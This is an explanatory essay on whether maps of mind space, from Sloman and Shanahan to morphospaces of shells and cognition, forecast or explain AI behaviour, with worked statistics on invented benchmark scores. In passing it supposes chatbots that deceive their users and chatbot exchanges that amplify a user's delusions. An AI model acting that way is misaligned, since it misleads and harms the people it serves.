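# Whether maps of mind space predict or explain anything about AI systems

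## What a map of mind space is and what it would take to test one

Mind space is the set of all minds that exist or could exist, treated as points that can be compared. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers map it by placing people, animals and AI systems along a few axes, such as intelligence, likeness to humans or capacity for experience. The idea goes back to *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, a 1984 paper by the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the roboticist Murray Shanahan includes every animal mind that has evolved on Earth, minds that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrial minds, and every form of AI that people might build.

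Researchers disagree about what such a map is good for. A talk synopsis from AISB (2026), a British society for AI research, expresses the hope that mapping minds without taking the human as the standard will shed light on animals' moral rights and on how much to worry about sentient AI. Suppose a chart has a bee near one corner, a person near the opposite corner and a chatbot between them, and someone asks whether the chatbot therefore plans better than a bee or is more likely to deceive its user. One answer is that nothing follows, because the chart's author chose the position by judgement and the chart is only an aid to thinking. Another is that quite a lot could follow if the position came from measurements and someone had checked predictions based on it. A sceptic might add that even a position that has predicted well only summarises what testers already knew, and that the chatbot's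 behaviour is explained by how its developer trained it.

Readers need a few terms to follow that argument. Most chatbots run on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's internal settings until it predicts a very large amount of text well. In post-training, they adjust the settings further, using example conversations and ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and responds in a certain manner. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, such as a few hundred maths problems with known answers. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, and anyone with access to the network can record them.

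A map of mind space is drawn if its author sets the positions by judgement, and measured if the author computes them from test results or activations. A map computed from test results may not match one computed from activations, because test results record what a system does and activations record what happens inside it.

### Sloman's proposal

Sloman expected the space of minds to have many divisions and many extremes, with thermostats and engine governors somewhere at the simple end. He wrote that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy" (quoted in Ball 2022, *The Book of Minds*), rejecting both a smooth scale of minds and a single boundary between things with minds and things without.

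The reason for expecting breaks came from computing. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, extracts fifteen properties from Sloman's paper, most of which are differences of kind rather than degree. For example, a system either can or cannot be re-programmed, model other agents, or put off a goal. If Sloman is right, a chart on paper is misleading because it shows a continuous range of points between the bee and the person, and many of those points may correspond to no possible mind.

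In Yampolskiy's summary, Sloman asked for a descriptive survey of what different minds can do and an exploratory study of how different virtual machines (roughly, systems described by the processes they run, whatever the hardware) might account for the survey's results. Sloman later paired the space of possible designs with a "niche space" of requirements a design might have to meet. Comparing two designs then reveals trade-offs along several dimensions and seldom shows that one is better overall.

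Sloman called for a map of mind space but did not draw one, and he told Ball that the call had been largely ignored. Ball disagrees, because several leading AI researchers credit the paper with a catalytic effect, but he also writes that the mapping "has still scarcely begun".

### Two plots, side by side

*Mapping Intelligence* (Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2018) begins its case for an "atlas of intelligence" with two plots side by side. The left plot is a chart that Shanahan published in 2016, with human-likeness on one axis and consciousness on the other. It covers a wide range of beings, and Shanahan uses it to think about minds very unlike ours. The positions of the dots are not based on measurements, and it is hard to see how they could be at present. As Shanahan (2024) notes, ascribing consciousness becomes more problematic the less human-like the candidate is. The vertical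 axis is therefore least reliable for the strange cases that make the chart interesting.

The plot on the right shows three groups of apes, counting humans as apes, as biologists do. The data come from *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, in which Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks. The ten tasks about the physical world included following a reward as cups changed places, judging which of two amounts was larger, and using a stick to reach food. The six about other agents included learning a trick by watching, finding food from a pointing gesture, and working out what someone was trying to do.

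On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both chose correctly on about 68% of trials on average, and orangutans on about 59%. On the social tasks, children averaged about 74%, while both ape species averaged between 33% and 36%. On a plot with one domain on each axis, children and chimpanzees are at about the same position on the physical axis but far apart on the social one.

Bhatnagar and colleagues call the contrast between the plots a trade-off between completeness and empirical grounding. They say little about why the trade-off exists, but the tasks make the reason fairly clear. A measured map needs tests that every subject can take, but a bee cannot point at a cup and a chatbot cannot hold a stick. Each new kind of mind added to the map rules out some of the shared tests, until few or none are left.

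Their solution was an atlas with an inventory of cognitive systems (people, animals, AI, hybrids and collectives), a catalogue of behavioural tests that users could combine into dimensions, and a store of results that anyone could add to and re-plot. They acknowledged that few test batteries work across species, let alone across species and machines. They also objected to the most common AI chart, which scales every score so that human performance equals 100%, calling it "Ptolemaic" because it puts people at the centre by construction. In *The Atlas of Intelligences*, a later scoping study, Boyle, Cooperrider and colleagues describe the atlas as a resource to help researchers find their way through one another's literatures, a much more modest aim than a common space of measurements.

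There is reason to doubt even the well-grounded plot. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) ran the battery on 13 macaques and 5 baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a great ape's. The monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. Chimpanzees outperformed macaques on spatial understanding and tool use, but on none of the social tasks. Monkeys and apes may really be that similar, but Schmitt and colleagues point out that the designers built the tasks around skills that matter in humans, so the battery may miss whatever apes can do that monkeys cannot. Two dots on the plot can be close together because the animals are alike or because the axes don't capture how they differ. Looking at the plot can't show which is true, because that depends on the battery's construct validity, the degree to which it measures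 the property it is said to measure.

### Ranking and distance

A map that only puts minds in order can place a chatbot "between" a bee and a person, but it can't show whether the chatbot is closer to the bee. That requires distances, which are much harder to obtain.

Yampolskiy quotes Ivan Havel, who imagined a space with one axis for every conceivable ability. Havel distinguished abilities that can be measured on a scale, abilities that can only be compared as "weaker" or "stronger", and abilities that are either present or absent. A drawn map usually mixes all three kinds and makes them all look as if they were measured on a scale.

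Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program and every program as a number, which puts all possible minds in one infinite list. The list has a definite order, but two neighbours on it may have nothing else in common.

The same percentage score can reflect different levels of skill on different tasks. Herrmann and colleagues warn that the absolute values of their percentages are "not especially meaningful", because on some tasks a subject could guess right half or a third of the time, while on others guessing was no help. If an animal chooses between two cups, guesses whenever it does not know the answer, and scores 60%, it knew the answer on only 20% of trials. With three cups, the same score means it knew the answer on 40% of trials, and on a task where guessing is no help, it means the full 60%.

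After correcting scores for guessing, someone must still decide how to space the scale. Suppose three systems score 50%, 90% and 99%. In percentage points, the middle system is much nearer to the top one (a gap of 9) than to the bottom one (a gap of 40). Statisticians often prefer log-odds, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones, because it gives due weight to the difference between rare errors and very rare ones. On that scale the systems sit at 0, 2.2 and 4.6, so the ranking is unchanged but the middle system is now slightly nearer to the bottom one. Any statement about which minds resemble each other most, or about clusters and empty regions, depends on such a choice, and its author should give a reason for it.

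### From a table of scores to a map

Herrmann and colleagues chose their two axes from a theory of primate cognition before they collected any data. Researchers who map AI systems often collect scores on many tests first, then derive the axes statistically, usually with principal component analysis (PCA) or factor analysis. The two methods produce similar-looking output but make different assumptions.

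Here are invented scores for four language models on three benchmarks, with the position that PCA gives each model on its first axis.

| Model | Maths | Coding | General knowledge | First PCA axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 | −40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 70 | −16 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 50 | +16 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 70 | +40 |

Each model can be pictured as a point in a room, with maths measured along one wall, coding along the other and general knowledge up from the floor. PCA finds the straight line through the middle of the cloud along which the points spread out most. Then it finds the line at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. In this table the first line is a weighted sum of 0.73 times the maths score, 0.67 times coding and 0.13 times general knowledge, each measured from its average. It captures about 91% of the total spread. The second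 line is mostly general knowledge and accounts for the remaining 9%. An analyst could therefore replace the three columns with one number per model and lose little information.

That number summarizes the test scores, but this analysis does not show that it measures "ability". The 91% depends in part on the choice of units. General knowledge scores vary less than the others here, so they count for little. If the analyst first rescales the tests to have the same spread, which is common practice, the first axis captures only about 73% and the weight on general knowledge roughly triples, to 0.38, even though the models are the same. PCA also produces a first axis from any table, including a table of random numbers, so the existence of an axis is not evidence for anything.

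Factor analysis assumes that each score is the effect of one or more unobserved variables, called factors, plus an error specific to that test. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests must equal the factor's influence on the first multiplied by its influence on the second. This prediction can be false, and it is for the table above, where the correlation is 0.98 between maths and coding, 0.45 between maths and general knowledge, and 0.24 between coding and general knowledge. With one factor, these correlations would require the square of its influence on maths to be about 1.8. That square is the share of the variation in maths scores that the factor accounts for, so it cannot exceed 1. A single common ability therefore could not have produced exactly these correlations.

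Four models are too few to support much of a conclusion, because correlations across so few can vary widely by chance. A factor model can fail in a way that PCA cannot, which makes it more of a theory. But it still leaves the analyst some freedom, because with two or more factors the axes can be rotated and the model will fit the data equally well.

Both methods work the same way whatever the numbers measure. Bhatnagar and colleagues reproduce a map by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) with two axes, agency and experience, that PCA extracted from a survey. The respondents had rated how much mind they ascribed to various beings, from robots to dead people. The map measures public opinion, so a robot's place on it is evidence about how people see robots.

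### Four jobs, and what would count against each

People use maps of mind space to illustrate, classify, forecast and explain. Much of the disagreement about whether a map is "right" comes from judging it by a use its author didn't intend.

A map that illustrates is a heuristic. It suggests questions but is not itself true or false. Bhatnagar and colleagues hoped their atlas would end up in schools and museums, partly to prompt such questions. No experiment on a chatbot could refute such a map, but evidence from its readers could show that it is a bad one. They might come away with a belief the author never meant to convey, such as that a dot halfway up the page marks something halfway to being a person, or they might ask only questions they would have asked anyway.

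A map that classifies minds has to meet further conditions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged creatures on the floors of a tower according to how they adapt, and Peter Godfrey-Smith later redrew the lower floors as a branching tree. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, sets out 14 abilities for characterising AI systems, chosen as clusters that a system could have separately. There is reason to doubt such a scheme if competent people using the same rules classify the same system differently, if no tested system has one of two listed abilities without the other, or if the members of a group share only the feature used to group them.

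A map's forecasts should be tested on held-out cases, meaning systems or tasks that played no part in building it. For example, the table above could be extended by placing a fifth model from its maths and coding scores and predicting its score on a fourth benchmark. A correct prediction is not enough by itself, because newer models mostly outscore older ones. Release date alone therefore predicts a fair amount, and a map has to do better than that. Forecasts by unaided judgement have a poor record here. Bhatnagar and colleagues recall that Steven Pinker said in 1994 that gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for decades, because he thought machines could not manage perception and action. By 2018 those looked like the easier things to automate, and Bhatnagar and colleagues put causal reasoning and theory of mind (the grasp of what others think and want) among the abilities that seemed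 out of reach, though that boundary has since moved too.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also sort the maps they collected by purpose, and they class both Shanahan's chart and the ape plot as "mostly explanatory or differential". Here "explanatory" has a loose sense, closer to "shows how things differ". In the stricter sense, a map explains if the properties its axes represent affect what the system does. One would test that by changing a property and watching the behaviour, or by finding a case where rival explanations predict different results.

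Herrmann and colleagues tested two hypotheses that predict different results. If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, children should outperform other apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from a social group, young children should do better on the social tasks and about the same on the physical ones. The researchers found the second pattern, which counts against general intelligence as the whole explanation.

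It is less clear whether the result supports evolved social skills. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, list the experiment among nine in which species was confounded with testing environment, prior preparation, recruitment and test procedure. In eight of the nine, including this one, age also differed. The children here were two and a half and the apes between 3 and 21. The data answer part of this criticism. A general handicap, such as discomfort at being tested through mesh, should have lowered the chimpanzees' physical scores too, but those matched the children's. The objection about preparation is harder to answer because it applies to the social tasks in particular. The children had grown up among adults who constantly point at things and hand them over. Herrmann and colleagues say that their apes had also grown up in close contact with people,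 but they lived in sanctuaries rather than human households.

Leavens and colleagues cite an earlier pointing experiment that included two apes raised in human cultural surroundings, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika. Taken on their own, those two performed comparably to the children. Two animals are too few to support a general conclusion, but testing a larger group of apes raised like children on the same tasks would decide the question. If those apes scored as high as the children on the social axis, the plot would still accurately record the 2007 scores, but the evolutionary explanation of the gap would be wrong.

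## The view that maps are pictures for asking better questions

The most modest view of these maps is that they are aids to thinking. Shanahan takes this view of his own 2016 chart of human-likeness and consciousness. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) reprints the chart with a warning that it is philosophically problematic and that its purpose is "purely rhetorical". Shanahan asks readers to assume, for the sake of the exercise, that both concepts make sense and that some entities have more of each than others. On this view, a map is good if it leads people to questions and hypotheses they would otherwise have missed.

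### What Shanahan does with his chart

In his 2018 talk, Shanahan asked how consciousness is distributed through the space of possible minds. He asked whether anything intelligent enough must be conscious, and whether human-level intelligence requires consciousness. He tended to think that human-level intelligence does not require it. These questions rarely come up when people think only about humans, in whom intelligence and consciousness occur together. He also suggested that aspects of consciousness that usually go together in humans could occur separately in an AI. His example was a machine that is aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer.

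That machine is hard to place on his chart, which has only one axis for consciousness. It would have high awareness and no suffering, and no single position represents both. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) defines an entity's capacity for consciousness as the extent to which the whole vocabulary of consciousness applies to it, from wakefulness to selfhood, but this leaves open how much each word should count. Anyone who accepts the point from the talk therefore has a reason to add axes to the chart. Defenders of heuristics would call this a success, because the chart made visible the assumption that consciousness is a single thing, and he could then question it.

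One corner of the chart is empty. Shanahan calls it the "void of inscrutability", and it is where a being would go if it were highly conscious and not at all like a human. He imagines an entity whose behaviour is as complex as a whole society's, but which nobody can make sense of or interact with in a shared world. Following the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he holds that words like "conscious" get their meaning from what people can observe and share, so they don't apply to something wholly inscrutable. He therefore rejects the idea that the entity either is conscious and belongs in the void, or isn't and belongs next to a brick, with no one ever able to find out which. If the entity goes on the chart at all, it goes next to the brick.

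The corner is empty, then, because of how Shanahan thinks the word "conscious" works, not because anyone searched the space and found nothing there. A reader who believes there is a hidden fact about whether the entity has experiences could put it in the void, and nothing on the chart would prove them wrong. The chart can show the two sides what they disagree about but can't settle it.

Evidence does bear on other positions. Shanahan's example is the octopus. A 2021 report for the UK government set out eight criteria for sentience and found, with high confidence, that octopuses meet seven of them. Parliament recognised octopuses as sentient the following year. People who had spent years watching octopuses also described what looked like moods and curiosity. This public evidence about behaviour and nervous systems gave people good reason to move the octopus's dot on the map.

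Shanahan places chatbots at the edge of the void because their language is very human-like, but they lack the body and the biological ancestry that people share even with a bee. He means chatbots of early 2024 without tools, images or memory between conversations, so the position may not fit current systems. It also combines likeness in how a system talks with likeness in how it works, which other philosophers treat separately.

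### The line from narrow AI to superintelligence

One argument for drawing such maps is that they weaken the habit of measuring every mind against the human one. In the synopsis of a 2026 talk, Ball warns that this habit leads people to treat AI as more human than it is and to mistake human thought for a mere algorithm.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise a common map that few people think of as one, the line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. Narrow AI handles a small range of tasks, however well. Human-level AI roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds them in almost all. Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" often rely on this line, because intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a single quantity.

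Chilson and Schwitzgebel, building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, argue that "human-level" is a poor marker. It shifts over time. For example, people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. It is also biased toward whatever humans happen to be good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard.

Their deeper objection is that an overall score requires weights, and no set of weights is best. Suppose system A scores 90 on written proofs and 30 on making sense of cluttered scenes, while system B scores 60 and 50. With equal weights, A leads 60 to 55. If scenes count double, B leads 53 to 50. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related complaint at a workshop reported in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). She said one common fallacy about AI is the idea that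 one can describe intelligence "purely", apart from the goals, biases and strategies of a particular kind of agent.

The choice of weights matters much less if scores rise and fall together, since most reasonable weightings then give about the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, writing that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. As evidence of weak correlations, they cite animals and Howard Gardner's theory that humans have several separate intelligences. Gardner's theory is contested, and people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Anyone with a table of scores can compute the correlations for AI systems, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't.

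They propose replacing the line with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly so if it uses the same mechanisms. A chatbot that passes for a person in conversation is outwardly familiar, at least in speech, but may be inwardly strange. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is the strangest intelligence people have met, because it did not evolve and has none of an animal's needs.

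These terms still measure everything from the human position, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel admit. They prefer an open bias to one hidden behind a supposedly objective scale. But two systems can both be very strange to humans and have nothing in common with each other, so the distinction is much less useful for comparing one AI with another than for warning people not to assume that an AI resembles them.

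### Whether "strange" forecasts anything

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to people, while outperforming them at tasks that seem hard, because a system that reaches the same results by a different process should make different mistakes. Their example is image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers can make these programs mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the data that people can't see, whereas critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

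This forecast is loose because it specifies no tasks, failure rate or date. One silly mistake by a leading system would confirm it, and if a system made no such mistakes, the testers might not have found the right task. A more precise version would rank a large set of tasks by how many people fail each one. If AI is strange in the intended sense, the tasks that the best models fail should match that ranking poorly, and the match should not improve much as models get better. Someone who expects AI to become human-like as it approaches human level would predict a closer match with each generation.

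Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict, more boldly, that as long as humans and AI are built differently, humans will probably keep some strengths that machines can't match. A system built very differently from humans that equalled or beat them at everything anyone tried would be strong evidence against this.

The main objection to this approach is that a picture that fits every outcome cannot be wrong. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the phrase "alien intelligence", calling it "an almost complete dodge" of most of the philosophical questions. If a brilliant answer counts as alien insight and a foolish one as an alien blind spot, calling a system alien rules out no answer it could give. The paper also rejects purely behavioural standards of intelligence, because two systems can behave identically while using very different procedures.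 The distinction between outward and inward familiarity partly answers this second complaint, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer no way to measure inward familiarity.

The usual reply is that people should judge a heuristic by the hypotheses it produces. For example, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several properties that "alienness" can refer to. An AI might know things that humans don't, or it might organise its knowledge by distinctions that humans don't draw. The claim that a particular system has either property could be false. To test the claim about distinctions, researchers could search a model's activations for a category that the model relies on and that human experts have never used. If a thorough search turned up only familiar categories, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

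This reply is right within its limits, but it needs more evidence than defenders of maps usually give. They would need to show that the hypotheses came from the map. One could give some researchers a map and others a plain list of the same systems, then compare the questions each group asks. The comparison would have to include bad questions, because a map can lead to those too.

### What a missing axis does

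Shanahan's brick shows how a chart can mislead. Shanahan notes that the inscrutable entity might be far from the brick if the chart had a third axis for complexity. The invented scores below, out of 10, show how much difference the extra axis can make.

| | Human-likeness | Capacity for consciousness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inscrutable entity | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Cat | 5 | 6 | 7 |

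On the first two axes, the entity is 1 unit from the brick and 7.2 from the cat. With complexity included, it is 9.1 units from the brick and 7.5 from the cat. Its nearest neighbour changes from the brick to the cat, although its scores on the first two axes stay the same.

Adding an axis to a chart can increase the straight-line distance between two points but never reduce it. So if two systems are far apart on a flat chart with sound axes, they differ. Closeness is weaker evidence of similarity, as with the monkeys and apes in the primate tests, because the systems may differ on an axis the chart leaves out. Two chatbots with the same maths and coding scores would occupy the same point on a plot of those scores even if one deceived its users far more often.

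### Wright's landscapes

Biologists have argued for decades over a picture with this problem. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright described evolution as movement over a landscape. Each point represents a combination of genes, and its height shows how well organisms with that combination survive and reproduce. Skipper and Dietrich (2012), in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*, call his diagram arguably the most influential visual heuristic in evolutionary biology.

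Wright's landscape did very well by the standard of producing hypotheses. It suggested a puzzle. Natural selection pushes a species up the nearest peak, but a higher peak may lie across a valley, and the species would first have to become less fit to reach it. Wright called finding a way across "the problem of evolution". He proposed that a species splits into small local groups whose genes drift by chance, until one group comes within reach of a higher peak and its genes spread. Gavrilets, in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, credits the 1932 paper with increasing appreciation of random drift and of how populations divide into groups.

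Wright knew that the drawing was badly incomplete. He acknowledged in the same paper that a true representation would need about 9,000 dimensions, as *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) recounts. Wright drew two, without labels, and added contour lines for height. His mentor had worried that biologists would not follow the mathematics without pictures. In 1988, the year he died, Wright wrote that he had become dissatisfied with the flat version but still saw no reason to change the diagrams. He thought the chance of reaching a higher peak depended only on how many gene replacements it took to get to the pass between the two peaks.

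In the late 1990s Gavrilets showed that the number of dimensions matters a great deal. He used percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies when scattered sites join into a connected path. Suppose that only one gene combination in 500 is viable, meaning good enough to survive, and that the viable ones are scattered at random. On a flat grid, where each combination has four neighbours, a viable one has less than a 1% chance of having a viable neighbour, so a species is stuck where it is. If each combination has 9,000 neighbours, an average of 18 are viable. Nearly all the viable combinations then join into one huge network, and a species can travel a long way through it by single changes without crossing a valley.

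The arithmetic assumes that viable combinations are scattered at random, though real ones may cluster, and it counts every combination as either good enough or not. Even so, it shows that peaks and valleys in three dimensions are a poor guide to what happens in thousands. Pigliucci concludes that the problem of crossing valleys may disappear. If it does, biologists spent decades on a question that arose only because they used the picture.

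Scholars disagree about what to do with Wright's adaptive landscape. His biographer, William Provine, thought deep flaws made it dubious as a heuristic, while the philosopher Michael Ruse defended it as valuable even if flawed. Skipper (2004), in *The Heuristic Role of Sewall Wright's 1932 Adaptive Landscape Diagram*, finds both analyses defective. Kaplan (2008), in *The end of the adaptive landscape metaphor?*, would drop the pictures and work directly with the results of formal models. Pigliucci nearly agrees, and says biologists should at least state whether their landscape shows individual genotypes, gene frequencies or physical traits, and stop trusting intuitions from low-dimensional versions. Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith (2008), in *Adaptationism and the adaptive landscape*, still use the framework to clarify how the importance of natural selection depends on the level of detail used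 to describe evolution.

Maps of minds can lead to the same kind of mistake. On a line, anything that moves from below human level to above it has to pass through human level, but with a second dimension it can go around. Schneider warns that people who expect to see a human-like AI system before a superhuman one could therefore be caught off guard. Gavrilets could check the biologists' picture against mathematics, but Shanahan's chart has no equations behind it, so there is no comparable way to correct intuitions about its distances and empty regions.

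A map with only two axes can do more than prompt questions. Pigliucci describes a model by Kavanagh and colleagues (2007) of the three molars in a mammal's jaw. Its axes are the sizes of the second and third molars relative to the first. The teeth develop from front to back, and in the model the size of each depends on the balance between molecules that activate growth and molecules that inhibit it. When another researcher applied the model to 35 living and extinct species, 28 fitted. The exceptions were three species of bear, three of raccoon and the horse. Two axes were enough for the 28 because a shared growth process links the sizes of the three teeth.

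## The view that clusters and gaps on a map explain

Some biologists and complexity researchers expect maps to provide explanations as well as good questions. They use morphospaces, which are spaces of possible forms, and treat both filled and empty regions as evidence. If many organisms fall in one region and none in the region next to it, something may be preventing the missing forms, and identifying it would help explain why organisms have the forms they do. The method comes from the study of fossil shells, where researchers have had sixty years to check it.

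### Raup's coiled shells

The American palaeontologist David Raup set out the method in *Geometric analysis of shell coiling* (1966). A coiled shell grows by adding material around its opening, so Raup described it as the path traced by the opening's outline as it revolves around an axis and expands. Four parameters determine the shell's form. S is the shape of the opening. W, the expansion rate, is the factor by which the shell's radius grows with each full turn. D measures how far the opening is from the axis, as the ratio of the coil's inner radius to its outer radius. Translation is the distance the opening moves along the axis on each turn, which is zero in a flat coil and large in a pointed snail shell.

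*Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form* recounts how Raup generated shells on an analog computer and displayed them on an oscilloscope. He assumed that the parameters were independent and that every combination was possible, so he could draw shells that no animal has ever grown. When he compared the generated shells with real ones, he found that most of the space of possible shells was empty.

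Ammonoids, extinct relatives of the squid, show how an empty region raises a question. Most coiled flat, so S, W and D are enough to describe them. If a shell has an outer radius of 10 mm, a W of 2 and a D of 0.3, its outer radius was 5 mm one turn earlier. The inner edge of the newest turn is 3 mm from the axis, so the new turn covers part of the old one. If D is 0.6 instead, the inner edge is 6 mm from the axis, which leaves a 1 mm gap between the turns and makes the shell an open coil. In general, the turns touch only if W is no greater than 1/D.

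Raup's ammonoids mostly lay on the side of that line where the turns touch. Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015), in *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, give the usual explanation that open coils are weaker and less streamlined. The rule is reversed for clams and other bivalves. Raup pointed out that their turns must not overlap, because otherwise the hinge between the two halves of the shell would not work. Someone could check both explanations without the map, by testing how shells break or how hinges move.

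Raup could call a region empty because his equations specified which shells belonged there. *Extinction and morphospace occupation* distinguishes theoretical morphospaces like his, derived from principles of growth or geometry, from empirical ones, whose axes come from measuring a sample. Most are empirical. These extend without limit in every direction, with no boundary between possible and impossible forms. The earlier table of four language models produced a space of this kind. The point at +100 on its first PCA axis is empty because a model there would have to score 123% on maths and 122% on coding, so the gap isn't evidence of a constraint on AI.

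### What later evidence did to the gaps

Raup's sample covered 405 genera, but only 44 were from the Paleozoic, the era in which ammonoids first appeared, according to Saunders, Work and Nikolaeva (2002), in *Shell Geometry in Paleozoic Ammonoids*. Their later paper, *The evolutionary history of shell geometry in Paleozoic ammonoids* (2004), tracked all 597 genera from the first 145 million years of the group's history. These genera were also crowded together, with just three combinations of W, D and S accounting for 72% of them and one accounting for 40%. But the empty side of the line had once been occupied, so open coils were possible, though they may have been a disadvantage. The earliest ammonoids included open coils, which died out in a mass extinction about 372 million years ago and did not reappear until the Triassic, more than 100 million years later.

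Tendler and colleagues tested a more precise explanation. If a shell has several jobs to do and no shape is best at all of them, their theory predicts that evolved shapes will fill a figure with sharp corners, each corner being the best shape for one job. The figure is a line for two jobs and a triangle for three. A cloud of points without corners would count against the theory. On a plot of W against D, 990 genera formed a triangle. One corner was close to the shape that encloses the most space for the least shell, another to the shape with the lowest drag, and the third to the shape that grows in diameter fastest.

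Ammonoids also went through three mass extinctions, and after each one the survivors' descendants filled much the same triangle again. The triangles for any two of these periods overlapped on 71% to 84% of the total area they covered. Adding S turns the triangle into a pyramid with five corners, and ammonoids refilled only part of this pyramid after the third extinction.

The evidence is better for some corners than for others. The drag figures come from experiments on plexiglass models in the 1970s, long before this theory existed. But Tendler and colleagues had no data on growth, and chose rapid growth from several possible explanations of the third corner. Palaeontologists already knew about the refilling, so it was not strictly a prediction. Descendants might have returned to the same shapes partly because they inherited the same way of building a shell.

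The explanation also depends on how a shell's thickness grows, which Raup's parameters leave out. Tendler and colleagues assumed that thickness stays a fixed fraction of the shell's radius. Okabe and Yoshimura (2017), in *Optimal designs of mollusk shells from bivalves to snails*, found that the best use of material would then be an impossibly tight coil. Tendler and colleagues' calculation has the same problem, since their most economical shape has a W of 1, so its radius never grows. Once Okabe and Yoshimura let thickness increase at a different rate from radius, the characteristic shapes of real shells made efficient use of material.

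A region can also be empty for historical reasons. In *Comparative shell shape distributions in Jurassic-Cretaceous ammonites and Jurassic-Tertiary nautilids* (1980), Ward compared 988 species of ammonite with 205 species of nautilid, the group that includes the living nautilus. While both groups were alive, their shapes hardly overlapped. After the ammonites died out, more nautilids had the moderately flattened, streamlined shells that had been common among ammonites and rare among nautilids. Nautilids could evidently build such shells, and Ward suggests that the extinction gave them the opportunity. But they never had as wide a range of shapes as the ammonites. Ward thinks this may be partly because the simple internal walls of a nautilid shell support flattened surfaces poorly.

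### From shells to minds

Nobody could have told these explanations apart by looking at the plot. Researchers also needed more fossils, measurements of drag and evidence from an extinction. They have so far had much less evidence for explaining the patterns on maps of minds.

In *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (2017), Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues started from wakefulness and awareness, the two scales on which doctors assess patients with brain injuries. In healthy people the two rise and fall together, but patients in a vegetative state can be awake without being aware, which is a good reason to have two axes. To include machines, Arsiwalla and colleagues generalised wakefulness to "autonomous complexity" (how a system regulates itself and reacts) and awareness to "computational complexity" (how it integrates information across tasks). They added a third axis, social complexity, because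 they think consciousness evolved to help animals deal with others whose intentions they cannot observe.

On all three axes, complexity is the information a whole system generates minus the sum of what its parts generate separately. One could measure information, for example, by how well a system's present state predicts its next state. Two switches, each set on or off at random, might swap settings at every step. Neither switch's setting helps predict its own next setting, but the two settings together predict the next pair exactly, which is 2 bits of information. The complexity is therefore 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each switch kept its own setting instead, the whole would still generate 2 bits, but each part would generate 1 bit, so the complexity would be zero.

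Arsiwalla and colleagues did not calculate this quantity for the systems on their map. They put humans in one corner as the benchmark and placed everything else relative to them. They defined social complexity as a property of a population, not an individual, so that axis describes a different thing from the other two. They placed Siri, IBM's Watson and the Go-playing program AlphaGo high on computation and low on autonomy and social complexity, and groups of cooperating robots low on computation and moderate on the other two. The middle of the map was "suspiciously vacant", which they took as a pointer to new classes of machine.

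Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, have since drawn three maps.

| Map | What it places | Axes |
|---|---|---|
| Basal | Cells, slime moulds, lab-grown tissues, robots made of living cells | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity |
| Neural | Animals, insect colonies, robots, AI programs | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents |
| Human–AI | People paired with AI systems | Complexity of the AI, human control over the interaction, depth of exchange |

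The main text labels one axis of the third map human control, but the drawing's caption labels it the human's cognitive complexity. The difference affects where to place the "humanbot", a person so closely attached to a chatbot that the exchange amplifies errors or delusions. Solé and colleagues say this can happen to people with high cognitive capacity. Such a person would be low on human control but could be high on cognitive complexity.

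On all three maps, large empty regions separate clusters of systems. Solé and colleagues argue that these gaps reflect evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of design. They write that a morphospace "helps explain" diversity as well as cataloging it.

They also state that their space "is not metric", because they placed systems only relative to one another. This alone does not disqualify the space. Distances in Raup's space are also hard to interpret, because his parameters have no common scale, and Gerber, who studies the geometry of morphospaces, notes that distance can be a poor guide to which forms evolution can reach. But anyone with a well-preserved shell can measure Raup's W, D and S, whereas the order of the systems on the cognition maps is a judgement.

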